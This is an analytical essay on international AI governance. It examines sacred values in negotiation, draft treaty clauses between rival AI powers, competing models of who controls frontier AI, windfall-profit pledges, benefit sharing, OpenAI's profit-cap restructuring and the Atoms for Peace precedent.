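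Abundance is a material reward, and some people react angrily to material rewards. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, tested this in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict by surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal that required their side to compromise on something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some saw only this deal. Others saw a version that added a material benefit for their side, such as money or prosperity. The rest saw a version in which the enemy also made a symbolic compromise over something it held sacred.

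Many respondents treated the issue as sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any benefit. Nearly half of the settlers saw giving up land this way. Among such respondents, adding a material benefit to a proposed deal increased anger and support for violent opposition, while adding a symbolic compromise by the enemy reduced both.

These were hypothetical deals, and the respondents were not negotiators. But a later study suggests that a technology can become sacred too. In 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, including Ginges, found that a small but politically significant part of the Iranian population treated the country's nuclear programme as sacred. Offering these people economic incentives to give it up increased their anger and disapproval. National leadership in AI could gain a similar status if governments keep describing it as a matter of destiny, though this is speculation.

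The logarithmic argument for abundance assumes that some amount would always compensate a party for what it gives up. No amount would compensate for giving up a sacred value, and increasing the offer from tenfold to a thousandfold may only make it look like a larger bribe. The survey mentions a lottery as the standard solution when two groups claim the same holy site. People who hold the site sacred would probably reject a lottery for the same reason, because agreeing to it means accepting some chance of losing the site.

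A drafter should therefore keep the promise of wealth well away from any clause about territory, faith or national standing. If the text must address these subjects, Ginges and colleagues' results suggest that an acknowledgement the other side finds hard to make would achieve more than money.

### A draft for two rival states

The following draft is for two hypothetical states that lead in AI and distrust each other. Officials could write clauses like these in an afternoon. A shared want is something both sides would still want after working out the details. An open question is one that both sides know they have not settled. A hidden conflict is a clause that both sides accept because they interpret it differently.

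| Draft clause | Mark | Problem and remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both countries will have energy, medicine and food that only the rich can afford today. | Shared want | Either state could pursue this alone, so it gives neither a reason to slow down. Keep it, but don't expect much from it. |
| Both states regard war between them, loss of control over AI and permanent rule by one over the other as failures. | Shared want, if both will sign all of it | A state that wants to delete the words about permanent rule has revealed something about its aims. Put this clause near the top. |
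| Each state will keep its own form of government. | Shared want of the two governments | Some of their citizens may disagree. State who agreed to the clause and who had no say. |
| Neither state will take an irreversible step without consulting the other. | Open question | The text needs a list of such steps. It must also say whether "consulting" includes a veto, which would cost the leader more. |
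| Both states will share fairly in the gains. | Hidden conflict | One may mean shares by population and the other shares by contribution. Write in a minimum for each and leave the rest blank. |
| Each state will keep the forces it needs to defend itself. | Hidden conflict | Each may need forces that the other finds threatening. Replace the clause with a list of weapons that both would give up. |
| Until abundance arrives, responsible actors will lead the development of AI. | Hidden conflict | Each state means itself. Name who will control the largest systems, or leave a visible blank. |
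| In return for development funds, one state will drop its claim to a disputed island. | Hidden conflict | The clause puts a price on something that people may hold sacred. Remove it. |

Drafters can test a clause by asking each delegation to write down separately what it would do in the next 12 months if both sides signed. If the two plans are compatible, the clause is probably a shared want. If neither delegation can answer, the question is open. If the plans clash, there is a hidden conflict. For the clause about responsible actors, both delegations would probably say they would keep building as fast as they could.

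Rewriting a clause that hides a conflict usually turns it into an open question. The clause on AI might become "Until abundance arrives, the largest AI systems will be under the control of ______." No leader would want to read that aloud at a summit, and some would refuse to sign it. But legislators, allies and the public could see where the dispute is, which they can't from the smoother version. Each blank should have a deadline and a named official from each side responsible for filling it, because the Dutch visions that lasted had people who kept working on them after the meetings ended.

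## Deciding who controls AI before the abundance arrives

Writers have proposed at least five answers to the question of who will control the largest AI systems. A coalition of democracies could control them, or a joint international project, or companies that anyone can invest in. Rival powers could each keep their own systems and inspect one another's, or everyone could stop building them. The same promise of cures, cheap goods and far greater wealth is compatible with all five.

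The differences are in who holds the strongest systems, who can stop them, and what a rival has left if the abundance never comes. The last matters because a rival usually has to give something up first, such as its own AI programme, and benefits later, if at all.

### A coalition that leads and then shares

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty within 5 to 10 years. Almost any government could endorse that part. However, he grants that abundance will not settle questions of peace or government. He expects AI to improve health by its nature but sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace, so he wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

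Amodei's plan is an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the time when the Cold War ended and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

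The coalition holds the strongest systems, and only its own members can stop them. A rival that accepts the bargain has given up competing with a stronger military power, so if the benefits never arrive, it has very little left. Even if they do arrive, the bargain could bring down the government of a one-party state, because Amodei also hopes that AI which dictators cannot block or censor will help dissidents everywhere. He admits that not everyone will share the political choices in his vision.

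In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that the strategy goes against the United States' own security interests, and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". China can make offers too. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Other countries may gain when the United States and China compete for their support, but sharing the benefits then becomes a way for the two to race.

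### A joint project with weighted votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. The United States could have built the network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States had to persuade some of the Europeans.

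A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes an AI version in detail. The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

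Other members, including companies, could buy up to 23 per cent of the project, but only countries would vote. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or just over two thirds of the vote. The founders' separate consent would then be the only check on the United States.

The note also proposes physical checks. The project would spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half of the centres in the United States, and give every founding country's leaders access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

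China could join but not as a founder, because the note presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. A country that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. The note reserves 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half allocated by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent of the total equity. If the abundance never came, China would have that small stake and the promise, but no frontier programme.

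### Shares in whoever wins

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes building on existing companies and property law. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals. The host government would regulate the companies but commit not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom suggests that a single country might be allowed to own up to, say, 20 per cent of a company. He thinks long-established property law may hold up better than a new institution that governments create for AGI, and that powerful people who own shares will defend it.

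The company holds the strongest systems here, and the host government can stop it by law. Other governments can vote their shares, regulate what the company sells in their own countries and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their soil. Bostrom also suggests giving some countries cryptographic keys. Each would regularly send a signal, and the data centres would run only while enough signals arrived. To let any *h* out of *M* countries halt them by withholding their signals,

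signals needed = *M* − *h* + 1.

With nine countries, requiring signals from four to keep the data centres running would let any six halt them, and requiring all nine would let any one country do so. Such a scheme could give a rival real power without giving it control, if the host could not remove the switch from data centres on its own territory.

Bostrom points out that shares are easier to believe in than a promise of galaxies, because their owners can watch the price go up. But like that promise, they pay off if the abundance arrives. If it doesn't, a rival owns part of a disappointing company. The rival would probably still have its own AI programme too. Bostrom concedes that a stake like this is "certainly not enough" to make the United States' rivals abandon theirs, and hopes only that they would hurry less. He adds that they might step back if racing became obviously and extremely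 dangerous, though that danger would give them a strong reason to stop under other arrangements too.

### Mutual inspection, or a halt

In Drexler's scenario, several powers keep the strongest systems and verify one another's steps. No power can order another to stop, so each relies on its own inspectors and defences. This arrangement is the best for a rival if the abundance never comes, because the rival still has everything it built. It also does the least to prevent a dangerous system, because every power can still build one.

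Under the halt that Katzke and Futerman favour, nobody has superintelligence, and any major power can start building it, which would end the halt. A rival gives up only the chance to build it first and keeps its current economy and weapons. But anyone who joined for the full abundance may find the delay hard to accept.

### Keeping the promise and changing the controller

A drafter can test whether a shared vision has settled anything about control. The drafter writes down the promised future, such as "AI will cure most diseases and make every country many times richer, and no one will use it for destruction," then adds a sentence naming who will hold the strongest systems until that happens. The drafter then changes only the name and asks each party whether it would still sign.

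The answers below are guesses based on what governments and companies have said and what each would give up. In a real exercise, the parties would answer for themselves.

| Who controls the strongest systems | United States | China | A US ally that supplies chip equipment | A leading US AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition led by the United States | Signs | Withdraws | Signs | Signs |
| Coalition led by China | Withdraws | Signs | Withdraws | Withdraws |
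| Joint project, 52% of votes for the United States | Might sign | Withdraws | Signs | Signs if it wins the contract |
| Joint project, equal votes for founders including China | Withdraws | Might sign | Undecided | Signs if it wins the contract |
| US company open to all investors | Signs if it can still regulate | Buys shares and keeps building | Signs | Signs |
| The United States and China, inspecting each other | Withdraws while it expects to keep its lead | Might sign | Objects to having no seat | Resists inspectors |
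| Nobody, because everyone halts | Withdraws | Depends where the halt falls | Undecided | Withdraws |

The promise is the same in every row, so disagreement about abundance can't explain the withdrawals. No row has firm signatures from both the United States and China. The two coalition rows are the most revealing because they differ by a single word. An American official who finds the first reasonable and the second outrageous can use that reaction to understand how China sees the first. The official may have good reasons for preferring a democratic leader, but those reasons concern political systems, and the promise of a richer future doesn't make them more persuasive to a one-party state.

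Finding the smallest change that would bring a party back then helps show whether it is acting out of fear or greed. China, for example, might join the US-led project in return for a key that could help halt the data centres, or it might insist on leading the project. If the United States refuses every version in which others could stop its systems, even when it could stop theirs, its partners should be wary of its assurances about sharing.

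### The Chinese objection to a slowdown

The test became less hypothetical in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling.

Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's official daily, responded with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's development first and then negotiate a slowdown from further ahead. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that it also accused him of trying to shut China out of global AI governance.

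The director of a Fudan University institute on cyberspace governance made the objection more carefully in a signed article for Global Times, writing that a slowdown "aimed at freezing an advantage" will struggle to win equal participation and lasting trust. He also criticised Americans who want to speed up, because he thinks both camps treat China's progress as a threat in itself.

The Chinese government has an obvious interest in buying better chips, so state media would probably have objected even to a fair proposal. But we can check the objection without judging anyone's motives. Suppose the United States scores 10 on some scale of AI capability, China scores 8, and each normally gains 4 points a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the kind of slowdown.

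| Rule for the next three years | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Both halt now | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Both slow to 2 a year | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Both slow to 2 a year, and chip controls hold China to 1 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Both may go up to 16 and no further | 16 | 16 | 0 |

A common speed limit preserves the gap but doubles the lead in time, because China now needs a year instead of six months to cover 2 points. Adding chip controls more than doubles the gap. A common ceiling restricts the United States just as much after three years, but it lets China catch up. The Fudan director's criticism therefore applies to a speed limit but not to a high enough ceiling. A halt at today's levels would also preserve the gap, so China's answer in the previous table depends on where the halt falls.

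Amodei would presumably answer that democracies need to avoid having an authoritarian power as their equal. That position is coherent, but it makes the slowdown partly a plan for keeping a lead, and a Chinese official could reasonably see it that way. Others in Washington don't want to slow down at all. NDTV reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China.

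China's counter-proposals wouldn't require much of China either. The Fudan director suggests that experts from both countries discuss how to assess advanced models and share information about major risks, while each side protects its trade secrets and security interests. He doesn't propose letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. A common ceiling would need something like those inspections, because if the United States gave up its lead, it would want to be sure that China had stopped at 16.

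### Companies, governments and citizens

People within each country also disagree about who should control AI. Amodei says his coalition will need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, which leaves open who prevails when they disagree. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs is afraid of giving such power to the US military under the current president. Someone could share that fear and still fully agree with what Amodei writes about curing disease.

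Bostrom sees an advantage in dividing power, since both the company and the government would have to go along with any misuse of the systems. But he also thinks that AI may advance too fast for ordinary regulation, leaving much to the judgement of a few people in key positions. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials working inside the company. Closer cooperation would also make each less able to check the other.

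Citizens would have a say as voters, customers and shareholders. Bostrom compares ownership models using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave each American an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, giving an index of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the index for the world's current share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Letting anyone who can afford it invest would therefore spread ownership somewhat more equally than American nationalisation, although people without savings would get nothing directly from either.

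The index also reveals little about control, since millions of people could share in the profits of a company that a handful of people run. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that the debate has concentrated on whether humans can control AI and neglected "who controls those who control the AI". By his account, industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution, at a time when owners still needed workers. If AI and robots can do the work and the fighting, elites lose much of their reason to share wealth. He describes this as an unlikely extreme, in which total output might even shrink. Even so, the possibility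 gives citizens a reason to ask for more than a promise that abundance will be shared.

A deal that wastes nothing can still be very unequal. Suppose a company and the citizens each have half a unit today and can produce 1,000 units if they reach an agreement. Under the agreement, each side gets what it could get without one, plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

| Situation when they bargain | Without a deal (company / citizens) | With a deal (company / citizens) |
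|---|---|---|
| The company still needs workers | 300 / 100 | 600 / 400 |
| AI has replaced the workers | 900 / 0 | 950 / 50 |
| AI has replaced the workers, but a public fund owns half the systems | 450 / 450 | 500 / 500 |

All three deals are efficient in the economist's sense, because neither side could get more without the other getting less. All three also make everyone far richer than today, since even 50 units is a hundred times what the citizens started with. Drexler's test for a good future therefore doesn't distinguish between them. The division depends on which side could do without the other when the bargaining began, and a vision that doesn't cover ownership in the interim leaves those starting positions to whoever owns the systems now.

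### Why silence favours whoever is ahead

Shared visions of abundance have a more serious problem than vague wording. Signing a text about the world after the transition to advanced AI doesn't show whom the signer would accept as the AI's controller. Yet that controller will decide whether the text is carried out, and could rewrite it.

A vision of abundance that doesn't say who will control AI benefits whoever is ahead. While delegations negotiate over how to share the benefits, the leading companies and countries keep building, and their position gets harder to challenge each month. The vision can even strengthen their claim to control. A front-runner can present its lead as a service to humanity, since somebody has to bring about such a good future safely. Critics of that lead can then look like opponents of curing cancer, so on this view the vision mainly makes everyone else more willing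 to wait.

Some writers' comments on their own visions support this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his earlier essay described the dream of a civilisation that had already reached adulthood and dealt with the risks. The 2026 survey of positive visions found that many others also assume the risks have been dealt with.

But the charge only partly fits *Machines of Loving Grace*, because the essay states who should control AI. A Chinese reader can see what Amodei wants and reject it. The charge applies better to joint declarations, which need signatures from people who disagree about control and can most easily get them by not mentioning it.

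### What the parties can leave open

The best reply is that people often cooperate without agreeing on fundamentals. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people settle particular questions while leaving the underlying principles open. For example, they can agree to protect an endangered species even if one person values it for its own sake and another for the medicines it might yield. If they had to agree on a theory first, the species might die out. Similarly, two governments could agree to keep AI away from the launch of nuclear weapons without agreeing on whether one party should rule China.

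Sunstein's argument is a good defence of cooperation between rivals but only a partial defence of shared visions. He was mainly defending agreement on concrete results among people who disagree about abstractions, whereas people who endorse a declaration in favour of abundance for all often agree on the abstraction but disagree about what to do in practice. His argument gives more support to a narrow deal on inspections, even if neither side accepts the other's reasons for it.

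Intelsat shows that putting off a dispute about control can work. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could expect a stronger position by then. The United States accepted this because it cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 per cent and began moving management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

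Each side got control when it mattered most to that side. The Europeans risked little by waiting, because a few years of control over telephone satellites could not give anyone permanent power over them. They were also allies of the United States. The Soviet Union, its rival, stayed out and launched its own smaller system in 1971. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grew over time, the United States might be less willing to make the same trade.

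Its partners should then be less willing to wait. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note is also interim, with permanent terms due no more than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. Five years after AGI could be the worst time for the weaker members to negotiate, because a founder that had taken full control of the systems by then would no longer need their consent. The kill switches and divided weights are supposed to prevent this, so postponing the permanent terms is safe only if those safeguards work. Bostrom also leaves the permanent government of a world with superintelligence until later, when decision-makers may have superintelligent advisers, but the advice could depend a good deal on whom those advisers serve.

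Postponing a disagreement fails when waiting lets one side settle it without the others' consent. Rivals can put off deciding how to divide distant galaxies, what makes a life go well, or why each of them wants peace, as long as nobody can settle these questions alone in the meantime. But they need to agree in advance on who may train the next, much stronger system, who holds its weights and who can switch it off, because whoever acts first may settle the matter for everyone.

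If the parties can't agree on one of these urgent points, they can at least agree on interim rules. A treaty could forbid any training run above an agreed size until they have decided who controls AI. Each month of delay would then hurt the front-runner, so it would have a reason to negotiate. If the front-runner rejects that rule but would sign the rest of the vision, the others should assume that it expects to decide who controls AI by itself.

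## Making promises of a future share believable

A leader in the AI race that promises a rival a share of future abundance may be strong enough to keep that share for itself when the abundance arrives. Several measures could ease this commitment problem by making the promise harder to break. A company can pledge its profits above a threshold. A leader can also give its rival equity now, deliver the benefits in stages, or place assets with a third party.

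### A pledge that costs little today

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. What a company owes would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of that output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything beyond. The small early payments are meant to show that the company intends to pay and to test whether the arrangement works.

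In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on the first $2.68 trillion of profit and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Signing the pledge would have been cheap for a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate its expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They also use this low cost to argue that the pledge would be legal. US courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could know at the time, so a pledge that was reasonable when they made it should remain lawful even if it later costs hundreds of billions. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued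 the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion.

The pledge would come under strain if enormous profits became more likely. By the same arithmetic, if their chance rose from 1 to 50 per cent, the expected cost would rise to about $32 billion, and managers would have fifty times the financial incentive to look for a way out. They could move profits to a subsidiary, exploit a loophole or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can deal with some of this, but not with a company that deliberately flouts its obligations. They accept that taxation might be better overall. However, a pledge needs only the companies' agreement, and the money can cross borders.

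### Shares, instalments and collateral

Equity gives the other side shares it owns from the start. Breaking the promise then means diluting or confiscating those shares, which everyone can see and alarms other investors. The controlling shareholders can still do this, and so can the company's home government. That government is most likely to act when the company has become important to national security, which is also when the shares are worth most.

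Delivering benefits in stages limits how much either side can lose at once. For example, a leading country could promise its rival 100 units of benefits in ten equal yearly instalments if the rival doesn't train its own frontier systems. If the leader stops delivering after three years, the rival loses the remaining 70 units but can resume building. This protection lasts only as long as the rival is able to resume. After seven years without training a large model, it may have lost its engineers and fallen too far behind to be a threat, and the leader could then stop delivering at little risk. The rival should therefore ask for the largest instalments early, or for the right to keep a research programme in reserve.

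A leader could also hand assets to a trustee, who would pass them to the rival if the leader broke its word. Everyone would then have to trust the trustee and the state that has power over it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves held in their countries. Since then, governments on bad terms with the West have had good reason to care where collateral would be kept.

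The size of the promised share is a harder problem. Collateral can discourage a breach early in the transition, but assets pledged today can't cover a breach after the economy has grown a thousandfold. A rising country can't compensate its rival in advance for the same reason, because it doesn't yet have the wealth it would need to share.

| Device | Who can break it | When breaking it is most tempting |
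|---|---|---|
| Pledge of profits above a threshold | The company that owes the money | When the profits arrive |
| Equity held now | Controlling shareholders or the host government | When the company becomes strategically important |
| Delivery in stages | Either side | When one side no longer needs the other |
| Assets with a third party | The trustee or the state with power over it | In a crisis, or once the promise is worth more than the assets |

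### When a pledge makes a race safer

A pledge might also affect how companies behave before there are any profits to share. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity is what a company loses if a rival wins safely. The winner now donates a share τ of the prize. Each company would rather keep the money than see it go to good causes, but prefers either to a disaster. Its "donation enmity", written *d* here, is 0.4 if the donation is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between the companies by

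(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − *d*τ).

The next table applies this to two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4. Their capabilities vary as in the earlier table on enmity. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

| Share of the prize the winner donates | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.49 |
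| 90% | 8% | 0.57 |
| Everything | 0% | 0.60 |

The companies do best under the strictest clause if their donation enmity is below about 0.56, because the safety they gain is worth more to them than the money they give up. With five companies, the limit rises to 0.80, because a more dangerous race leaves each with less to lose by signing. Bova and colleagues find the same pattern when capabilities are closer together or enmity is higher.

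But the clause in *The Windfall Clause* is far too weak to have this effect. The company in the 2060 example gives away about 10 per cent of its profits, which lowers the chance of disaster only from 42 to 40 per cent. Even a company whose profits equalled the whole world's output would owe less than 47 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to spread wealth, but to slow a race it would have to take much more from the winner.

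A smaller pledge can be enough once everyone knows who is ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader in this race would normally choose a safety level of 0.4. With a pledge of 71 per cent, it could take every precaution. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to 0.71, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.57. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would seldom want to leave the clause in the middle of a race, although the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge.

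This is good evidence about leaving early, but a breach after the race is more worrying. Once the leader in the example has won safely, honouring the pledge is worth 0.71 to it and keeping everything is worth 1, yet the model assumes that it honours the pledge. The table also shows how much it matters if the companies doubt this. If they see only a 50 per cent chance that any winner would honour a promise to donate everything, the promise has the same effect as a fully believed promise to donate half, and the chance of disaster is 28 per cent. If they see only a 10 per cent chance, the promise achieves almost nothing.

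In the model, every competitor must also sign. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when all of them have joined, so nobody risks being the only signatory, but they leave cross-border clauses for later research. They also assume the winner can divide the prize, but donating profits would do little to reassure a government that fears the winner's military power.

### Benefits that a giver can take back

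*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. How easily the giver can take each one back matters a great deal to a recipient deciding whether to trust an offer.

Access to AI systems is the easiest kind of share to withdraw, because a company or government can close an account overnight. A country whose schools and hospitals depend on a foreign system might then be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use that dependence to force policies on the recipient.

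A giver can't easily recover money it has already transferred, but it can stop the next payment. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' longstanding aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

Chips, trained engineers and freely downloadable models are the hardest gifts to take back, so they make a promise to share most believable. They are also the most useful to a country that wants to build its own frontier systems. Dennis and colleagues cite race models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between two states and draws the weaker one into a race it would otherwise have avoided. If a shared system turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall it. A giver could monitor how the recipient uses shared chips, or build controls into them, but then the recipient again depends on the giver's goodwill.

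Money may therefore be the best compromise between rivals, especially if it comes early. Dennis and colleagues think a credible promise of money and useful technology could persuade a state that is behind in AI to cut its own investment and accept the benefits instead. They would give some benefits only to states that follow safety standards. But they expect sharing with a competitor to be much harder politically than with a partner, and most of their proposals concern poorer countries.

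They recommend starting now with low-risk projects such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for farming and health care. These projects are too small to compensate anyone for giving up a race, but they would show whether the givers keep their promises. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) likewise try to balance wider access against safety, and warn that AI development could leave out billions of people.

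### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the best-known promise to share AI profits. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. Everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. If a first-round investment of $10 million earned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion.

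OpenAI negotiated its profit cap separately with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites a 2021 remark by chief executive Sam Altman that the cap was by then in single digits. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those reports were right, a cap would have doubled about every four years, and an investment that grew more slowly than 20 per cent a year might never have reached it.

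In the announcement, OpenAI also left itself room to change its structure, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Unlike the investors, the people who were supposed to receive the surplus had no contract with the company.

OpenAI began to change the structure in late 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control but the cap would end. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies.

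In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers gave a more practical reason for changing the company's structure. They said that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of it, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon.

The new arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI calls this additional stake "significant" but doesn't give its size.

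How the exchange turns out depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table below assumes that the old caps would have limited total returns to everyone but the nonprofit to $1 trillion. That figure is invented, and the table leaves out a smaller capped stake that the nonprofit held.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
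| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus anything from the warrant |

The nonprofit gained if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but lost if AGI creates the abundance that the cap was designed for.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the nonprofit has real wealth now instead of a claim that might never pay out. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the money comes "before AGI arrives" and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. If the company had been unable to raise money, the nonprofit might also have ended up with a large share of very little. In its letter to California, OpenAI argued that the alternative was to lose to companies with no charitable mission.

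Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, argued that dropping OpenAI's profit cap would give investors potentially extraordinary wealth that had belonged to the public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he put the nonprofit's fair share at more than half of the company.

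Control is also disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a product's release, but it also quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain warned in May that the nonprofit might not even be able to dismiss directors, but the final terms gave it that power.

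The exchange may have been sensible for a nonprofit that needed money and doubted it would ever see the surplus. But it is a discouraging example of how long promises about abundance last. OpenAI rewrote the promise before there was any great surplus to share, because investors took the possibility of one seriously. The attorneys general used their legal power over the nonprofit to preserve its control, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records, but nobody with comparable power insisted on the cap.

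### Atoms for Peace

Governments made a similar promise about nuclear energy. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United States, the Soviet Union and other nuclear states give uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and supply it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower hoped this would leave less material for bombs and build trust without the inspections the two sides had failed to agree on.

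In his diary that month, he also wrote that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised another objection in 1954. He pointed out that power reactors produce plutonium, so helping other countries build them could spread the means of making bombs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but never became a large bank of nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply other countries through their own agreements, which let them choose whom to help. The agency mostly provided technical assistance and inspected civilian plants to check that nobody was diverting material to weapons.

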